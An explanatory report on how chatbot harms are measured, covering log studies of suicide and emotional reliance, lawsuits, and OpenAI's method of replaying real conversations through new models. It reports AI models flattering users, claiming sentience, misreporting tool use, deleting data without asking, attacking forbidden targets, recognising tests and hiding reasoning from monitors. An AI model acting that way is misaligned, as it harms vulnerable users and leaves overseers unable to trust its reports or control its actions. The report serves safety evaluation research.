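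Emotional attachment seems to grow in a similar way. In the logs Moore and colleagues studied, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express romantic interest within three messages of the user doing so, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. One user asked the chatbot for a text that would preserve its personality and pasted it into a series of new conversations, so starting over did not reset the relationship.

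Moore and colleagues also linked such messages to longer conversations. For each code, they compared messages with and without it at the same relative point in a conversation, and estimated how many messages were still to come. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. After the chatbot claimed to be sentient, it was more than 50% longer.

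This method cannot show whether flirtation and talk of consciousness keep people talking. Halfway through a conversation of 1,000 messages, 500 remain, but halfway through one of 20, only 10 remain. Any topic that appears mainly in long conversations will therefore seem to predict that many more messages will follow. The result would look the same if chatbots became romantic only because conversations had already run to hundreds of messages. Moore and colleagues accept that the topics could be either a cause or a result of heavy use. A company could test this by making its chatbot decline romance for a random half of its users and comparing how long the two groups talk.

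Safeguards can also weaken in long conversations. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August over ChatGPT's part in his death. TGRT Haber's *ChatGPT ile konuşanlar dikkat! 'Bazı' konuşmalarınızı polise bildirdiğini itiraf etti* reports that OpenAI admitted some failures in mental health crises in a post published the same day. In the post, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards are more reliable in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training can weaken as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later give a reply that breaks its own rules.

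### Allegations and findings

Unlike OpenAI's statement about ChatGPT in general, the Raine lawsuit concerns one death. It alleges that ChatGPT advised the boy on how to kill himself, and OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. Many similar claims have followed. Moore and colleagues mention seven lawsuits filed against OpenAI in November 2025, with allegations of dependency, addiction, delusions and suicide. *'Tell Everyone'* (Cole, 2026) describes a man who died at 40 after allegedly becoming emotionally reliant on ChatGPT.

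In December 2025, 42 US state attorneys general wrote to chatbot companies demanding safeguards against sycophantic and delusional output. In June 2026, several states subpoenaed OpenAI in an investigation of user safety, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026). A subpoena demands evidence, and the number of lawsuits or investigations doesn't show that any particular claim is true.

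If a family claims in a lawsuit that a chatbot wrote a certain sentence, the stored conversation will usually confirm or refute it, although lawyers choose which passages to quote and the surrounding messages may change their meaning. It is far harder to establish that the sentence contributed to a death, because nobody can observe what the person would have done without the chatbot. Lawsuits can help establish what the chatbot wrote, since a court can order a company to produce complete logs and internal documents that no researcher could get.

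Some cases come to light only by chance. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst who died by suicide in February 2025. She had confided for months in a ChatGPT persona she called Harry, while her parents, best friend and therapist did not know how serious her condition was. Months after her death, her friend asked to see her laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation. Without that request, her death would have looked unconnected to a chatbot. The log doesn't show whether the chatbot made things worse by letting her avoid telling anyone else, or whether she would have told nobody anyway.

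Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, wants OpenAI to give researchers the conversations of users who have died. Complex's *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother Over ChatGPT's Role* reports that Altman has refused to share them without those users' consent, and has said that even experts aren't sure how a chatbot should handle suicidal users. Reiley replied that researchers need the data to find out.

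Both have a point. Rottenberg hid her distress from everyone close to her, and she might not have wanted strangers to read about it. But if researchers see only the logs that relatives happen to find and choose to share, they will keep working with samples like the one Moore and colleagues used. OpenAI could ask users whether researchers may read their conversations after their death. That would respect their wishes, though people who agree might differ from those who don't.

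Reiley also asked ChatGPT to assess its own conduct, and it replied that it had done wrong and that an apology was warranted. Its reply is weak evidence about what happened, because a chatbot that tends to agree with its users would probably have agreed with her.

### How many users are in distress

OpenAI has published its own estimates, which cover all ChatGPT users, not only known tragedies. In October 2025, according to NPR, it estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". Among 900 million weekly users, that is about 1.35 million people. Aktuálně.cz's *Milion uživatelů přiznalo ChatuGPT sebevražedné myšlenky, ten upravil algoritmus* reports a second estimate, that about 0.07% show signs of mental illness such as psychosis or mania, or roughly 560,000 of the 800 million weekly users the company had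 at the time. The same article says more than one percent of users have suicidal intent, but its own figure of about a million people out of 800 million is close to 0.13%, which is consistent with NPR's number.

These estimates measure how many people in distress use ChatGPT, not how many people it has harmed. People had suicidal thoughts and manic episodes before chatbots existed, and some of those 1.35 million may have got useful help. To estimate harm, OpenAI would have to know how ChatGPT answered them and what happened to them afterwards.

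The units also differ from those in the Claude study, so a reader cannot simply compare the percentages:

| What the company's researchers counted | Product | Share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | ChatGPT | 0.15% | Users in a week |
| Signs of mental illness, such as psychosis or mania | ChatGPT | 0.07% | Users in a week |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | Claude | About 0.3% | Conversations |
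| Severe potential to distort beliefs | Claude | 0.076% | Conversations |

Explicit indicators also miss people who speak indirectly. Moore and colleagues note that users may refer to suicide through euphemisms, and some of the chatbots Clark tested missed a veiled wish to die. An automated search can also mistake a song lyric or a piece of fiction for a threat. Moore and colleagues revised their tool many times to separate role-play from sincere statements, and they recommend treating any percentage from an automated search with caution until people have checked a sample by hand.

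### Reading the evidence in time

Logs can also protect a user who is still talking, but only if somebody acts on them soon enough. In its August 2025 post, OpenAI said it sends conversations in which users plan to harm others to a small team of human reviewers, who can ban accounts and refer serious threats to the police. It did not then refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. In the later *Our commitment to community safety*, OpenAI says it notifies the police of imminent and credible threats to other people, and that mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases.

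If human reviewers spent only ten minutes on each of the 1.35 million people who show signs of suicidal planning each week, the work would take 225,000 hours, or about 5,600 full-time staff. Ten minutes would not be nearly enough to read a log like Rottenberg's. No company is likely to hire that many people, so software has to choose which conversations a person reads.

Better software would reduce the work, but it also makes mistakes. Moore and colleagues checked by hand the user messages their model had flagged and confirmed 69 of the 81 flags for suicidal thoughts but only 82 of the 133 for violent thoughts, despite setting a strict threshold. With similar accuracy, more than a third of the messages flagged as threats would be false alarms. A stricter threshold would save reviewers time but miss more real threats.

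A small shortage of reviewers causes long delays if it lasts. The number of unread conversations grows by the difference between the flags that arrive each day and the flags that reviewers clear:

unread conversations = (new flags per day − flags cleared per day) × number of days

If 12,000 flags arrive each day and reviewers clear 10,000, 60,000 conversations will be unread after 30 days. Reviewers who work in order will then reach a new flag six days after it arrives, far too late for someone in immediate danger. In its monthly report, the company could truthfully say that its software had detected the danger, although nobody had read the conversation in time.

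Reading the most alarming messages first makes sense for threats and suicidal plans, but it leaves slow harms until last, because a person who is gradually losing touch with friends or with reality may never send a message that looks urgent. To catch those cases, a company would have to link each user's private conversations and rank users by how those conversations change over weeks. Anthropic's researchers avoided linking conversations by studying only single ones.

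Moore and colleagues suggest that trained crisis responders could join flagged conversations, since many of the people they studied had repeated crises while chatting, and a hotline number may not be enough for everyone. This would bring in a person while they could still help, but it would take even more staff than reading the logs, and some users might stop confiding in a chatbot if they knew a stranger could join.

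## Replaying real users' conversations through a model before release

Logs usually reveal a fault only after it has affected people, but a developer can use the logs of an old model to test a new one before release. OpenAI calls this Deployment Simulation. In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI says it has already used the method to find blind spots in its other tests and to inform launch decisions. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI measured how well the method predicted the behaviour of four models in the GPT-5 series.

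### How the method works

The researchers draw a random sample of user messages from recent ChatGPT conversations and keep everything that came before each message. They delete the old model's answer and everything after it, and the new model writes its own answer. If someone asked GPT-5.2 in January for help with a difficult email, the researchers may have used that request to test GPT-5.4.

An automated audit then searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. For each known fault, the researchers write instructions for a grader, another AI model that flags answers with that fault. The share of flagged answers is their forecast of how often the fault will occur after release. Once the new model is public, they run the same graders on its real conversations and compare the actual rate with the forecast.

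Because the sample of conversations is random, the share of bad answers is an estimate of how common such answers would be in real use. The sample also includes requests that no tester would have thought of.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 faults, including hateful content and false claims about the results of a web search. They compared the replay with two simpler forecasts. One came from OpenAI's existing test, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The other assumed that each fault would be as common in the new model as in the previous one.

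The comparison with difficult prompts covered nine faults across three model changes, 27 cases in all. In 13 of them, the real rate of the fault rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these 13 cases and the difficult prompts in 7. Three of the five cases that only the replay got right concerned extremist content. No model had failed any of the difficult prompts on extremism, so those prompts predicted no change each time. Without the three extremism cases, the replay was right in 9 out of 10 and the difficult prompts in 7. Across all 27 cases, including those with small changes, the replay was right in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16.

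The replay's forecasts also correlated strongly with the real rates (0.91 on a logarithmic scale), but almost any sensible forecast would correlate well because some faults are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the replay and 0.87 for assuming the previous model's rates.

| Fault | Replay's forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.2's real rate | GPT-5.4's real rate |
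|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 10.6 | 12.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |

All rates are per 100,000 answers.

To score the forecasts, the researchers measured how surprising the real results would be if each forecast were true. For a forecast rate p, and K faulty answers among N real ones:

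average loss = −[K × ln(p) + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] ÷ N

The replay had a lower loss (lower is better) than the previous model's rates for 11 of the 20 faults, but its average loss was no lower. Its better result on lying about tools and its worse result on fabricated facts almost cancelled out, and calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining shortfall.

The replay did better on the faults where a forecast was most needed: for 8 of the 11 whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, its estimate was closer to the actual rate than the previous model's rate was. A developer can't know beforehand which faults will change that much. But using the previous model's rates as a forecast means always predicting no change, which can't warn of a new danger however accurate it is on average, so the replay is still more useful as a warning.

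Calculator hacking is when a model uses the web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The replay forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, about a twentieth of the real rate. To find out why, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4, which should have reproduced the real rates. It didn't, so the error came mainly from the replay set-up, which did not run the model or its tools quite as ChatGPT does. The researchers estimate that with a perfect set-up, the largest error for any kind of failure would have been a factor of about 2.5.

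The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were also not quite made before its release. The team registered a first set on 6 March 2026, then improved the set-up and registered a second set on 20 April, after the release but before looking at the results. Only the second set was clearly better than the difficult prompts (p = 0.006, against 0.13 for the first). The researchers later corrected an error that had made the difficult prompts look worse than they were, which weakened the result to p = 0.047. They say this figure should not count as confirmation, because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes.

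Later checks are incomplete. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the next model, calls the method "still experimental". OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that by July the set-up had changed too much for the company to fairly compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts with what happened. The method's value depends on that comparison, which shows whether the forecasts were accurate.

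The search for unknown faults has had only one real success. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers showed afterwards that their audit would have found it before release. It was the only new kind of misbehaviour that they knew of in ChatGPT during the period. Because it was fairly common, finding it is little evidence of how well the audit would detect rarer kinds.

### Replaying the work of coding agents

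An agent that writes software is harder to replay than a chatbot because each step may depend on files, websites and programs that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to prevent. OpenAI therefore uses another AI model to imitate the tools' responses. When that model had a copy of the original code, the original session, past tool responses and read-only access to network services, its imitation was so realistic that a model asked to pick the real session chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a perfect imitation.

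OpenAI has used this version to forecast how its models would behave in its own employees' coding work. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the replay predicted more serious overreach, such as deleting cloud data without asking, than GPT-5.5 had shown. Monitoring of real use inside the company found an increase of similar size. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a replay of more than 54,000 such tasks in which Astra received about half as many serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol.

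Employees' ordinary tasks cover only some of the situations in which an agent can misbehave. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking problems and added a second, forbidden route to success. GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting, mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden route in 55.4% of attempts. A random sample of employees' work would contain almost no such situations, so testers have to build them.

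### Whether models recognise the test

OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that models' awareness of being tested had already affected the results of some tests of their behaviour.

Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work as real use or a test, each in a fresh session. It labelled as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones, and 98.9% to 100% of the records in each group of conventional tests. The real conversations it mislabelled mostly involved people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments.

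The researchers also looked for metagaming, in which the model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored. It appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.076% of replayed ones, but in 62% of tests for scheming and 76% of tests for cheating.

This is strong evidence that replayed conversations look real to the model. The comparison with conventional tests is less informative about red-teaming, because those tests included mathematics exams and coding exercises, whose format makes them easy to recognise as tests. A human red-teamer playing a worried parent could be much harder to recognise, and the comparison did not include such conversations.

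Searching a model's reasoning also works only if the reasoning shows what the model is doing. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra includes less incriminating information in its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and models of Astra's class could evade such monitoring under adversarial conditions. The grading of several of the 20 faults has the same weakness. For example, the grader marks a fact as fabricated only if the model's reasoning indicates that it is false.

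### What one regenerated answer leaves out

The user's messages in the sample were all written to the old model, and the conversation stops after one reply from the new model, so the user never responds to that reply. This limitation matters most for harms that build up over many turns.

An invented example shows how large the error could be. Suppose users make doubtful claims, a chatbot endorses a share E of them, and each endorsement leads the user to make R further claims on average. Then one initial claim leads to this many claims in total:

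total claims = 1 + ER + (ER)² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − ER)

Suppose R is 1.5, so each endorsement leads to 1.5 further claims on average. If the old model endorses 40% of claims, one initial claim leads to 2.5 claims in total, of which the model endorses one. If the new model endorses 60%, one initial claim leads to 10 claims and 6 endorsements. Replaying the 2.5 claims that users made to the old model would produce 1.5 endorsements from the new one, a predicted rise of 50%, whereas the actual number of endorsements would rise sixfold.

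OpenAI's data suggest that nothing this dramatic happened between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. When researchers ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own users, who had been reacting to that model, instead of conversations from GPT-5.2's users, no fault's rate changed by more than a factor of about 2.5. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not improve the forecasts much. But the two models behaved similarly in many respects, and the GPT-5.4 conversations came from a two-week period soon after its release, which is too short to show what happens to someone who talks to a chatbot for months.

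The forecast for emotional reliance, which covers answers that encourage unhealthy dependence on the chatbot, was too low by a factor of three. A change in what users wrote could explain only part of this, because that effect never exceeded a factor of 2.5. The replay set-up must also have contributed. OpenAI would have expected this fault to become slightly less common, but it became about two and a half times as common. The 13 cases described above do not include this fault because the test of difficult prompts did not cover it.

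The sample also leaves out people who don't let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. The researchers excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files and Temporary Chats, which ChatGPT does not keep in a user's history. Someone ashamed of what they are asking may well choose a Temporary Chat. The sample also can't include people the new model attracts to ChatGPT, for example because its warmer manner makes it better company.

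OpenAI says that replaying conversations can't measure faults that occur in fewer than about one in 200,000 messages, and that the method complements red-teaming but doesn't replace it. The graders mark one answer at a time, so they would also miss a harm in which no single answer breaks a rule.

### Would it have caught the GPT-4o update?

Any answer is an inference, because the published trials start with GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, a little over three months after it withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

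The flattery itself should have been easy to detect, because it occurred in ordinary conversations and users recognised it in single replies. Without reproducing months of use, OpenAI could have replayed conversations from GG, the March version, through HH, the version it was about to release. Suppose a grader had found excessive flattery in 5% of GG's answers and 10% of HH's. With 2,000 answers from each, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.8 percentage points, so a 5-point gap would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

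However, OpenAI would have needed a grader that checked for flattery. Sycophancy is not among the 20 faults that Williams and colleagues tracked a year later. The nearest are emotional reliance and the reinforcement of delusional or paranoid beliefs, and OpenAI did not create test sets for those two until an update in October 2025. The general search for new faults might have found sycophancy, but only if the auditing model treated warm agreement as a fault, and a model that OpenAI had trained partly on people's approval might not have done so.

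The replay would probably have understated the problem too. GG was already too agreeable, so comparing HH with it would have made HH look better than it was. A replay without users' stored memories would also have missed the extra sycophancy that memory sometimes caused.

Replaying conversations would have been most useful combined with the impressions of the expert testers who thought HH felt off. If one of them had said that the model praised people too eagerly, a colleague could have written a grader to detect such praise and replayed a few thousand conversations. Managers could then have weighed how often it occurred against the good A/B results, though they would still have had to decide how much flattery was too much.

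### Public conversations for outside researchers

Only the company has its users' conversations, so outsiders can't repeat any of these tests. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried WildChat as a substitute, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. People got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for letting the organisers publish their conversations without their names.

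Sheahan and Carroll of OpenAI had five of the company's models write a new final answer to about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared each fault's rate with its rate in real ChatGPT traffic. On average, the estimates for the three newest models were within a factor of about three of the real rates. Williams and colleagues report an average error of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations. Using WildChat, they also correctly predicted which of two models would have more of a fault 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

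Some errors were much larger than average, with about one in 20 estimates off by more than a factor of 11. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six faults most closely related to agents and tools, such as lying about tool results, than for the others. People in 2023 rarely asked chatbots to do long tasks with tools, so WildChat contains few such conversations.

WildChat also seems a poor source of evidence about personal harms that develop slowly. About two thirds of the conversations in the sample contained at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. People who had agreed to publication probably left out their most private troubles. Outside scrutiny would be most valuable for these harms, since lawsuits and relatives currently supply much of the public evidence.

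Outsiders also can't see the full reasoning of most commercial models. Without it, the average error for deception and similar faults rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

WildChat allows comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll collected answers to 10,000 of its prompts from 15 models made by four developers, and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each answer contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also appeared in published results from Petri, Anthropic's automated tool for provoking serious misbehaviour, and the WildChat and Petri rankings agreed on 53 of the 55 pairs of models.

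Sheahan and Carroll aren't sure what this agreement means. Everyday conversations may reveal a general tendency that also governs a model's behaviour when the stakes are high. Or Petri's overall scores may depend mostly on ordinary mistakes, in which case neither ranking would be much evidence about rare, dangerous behaviour. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. Using an older model as the judge barely changed the ranking, but that model was also made by OpenAI.

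### Software that plays the user

A developer can test longer conversations without real people by having an AI model write the user's side. OpenAI does this for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. The simulated user reacts to each answer, so the conversation can go in different directions, and a grader marks every chatbot reply, not only the last. OpenAI describes these users as realistic but adversarial and says the tests are deliberately hard, so the failure rates don't measure how often the chatbot fails in real use.

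Still, a better score should normally go with fewer failures in real use. The scores in the GPT-5.6 system card and the real rates published by Williams and colleagues allow a rough comparison of GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4:

| Fault | Unsafe replies to simulated users | Real cases per 100,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 2.5% → 1.5% | 3.5 → 5.2 |
| Emotional reliance | 4.7% → 1.5% | 12.6 → 32.1 |
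| Self-harm | 4.5% → 2.3% | 5.1 → 3.7 |

GPT-5.4 did better on all three faults with simulated users, but in real use only the fault involving self-harm became less common. The rise in emotional reliance is the hardest result to dismiss. GPT-5.4 may have handled each difficult conversation better while more people had such conversations with it, or the simulated users may not have behaved like the people who become emotionally reliant.

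The comparison has other weaknesses. OpenAI may have tested later versions of both models than the ones people were using, and its graders may have applied different rules in the two settings. The mental health figures also depend on few cases, about 36 among some 700,000 GPT-5.4 answers. OpenAI warns in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* that, because such conversations are rare, small differences in measurement can greatly change the reported rates.

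Both methods suggest that GPT-5.6 Sol improved on GPT-5.5, but by very different amounts. Unsafe mental health replies to simulated users fell from 18% to 0.9%, while the replay of real conversations forecast a fall of about 40%. The 40% is a forecast, not a measurement of what happened after release.

There is good reason to doubt that simulated users behave like people in distress. Someone in a crisis may stop replying for a day, come back calmer or angrier, or hide the most important fact. A simulated user can complete a hundred turns in minutes, but it can't lose sleep or stop seeing friends. In the psychiatric intake study described earlier, automated tests ranked two models in the same order as psychiatrists who played the patients, but that shows only that software can resemble a professional's idea of a patient.

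OpenAI checked its imitation tools by asking a model to tell real sessions from simulated ones, and it could check simulated users in the same way. Its description of the mental health tests mentions no such comparison. Researchers could take real conversations that users had agreed to share, hide everything after the tenth message, and have the software write the user's side from there. Even if a judge couldn't tell the real messages from the simulated ones, the conversation as a whole could still develop in a way that real ones don't. The researchers would therefore also need to compare how often the real and simulated users became more dependent, deluded or desperate by the end.
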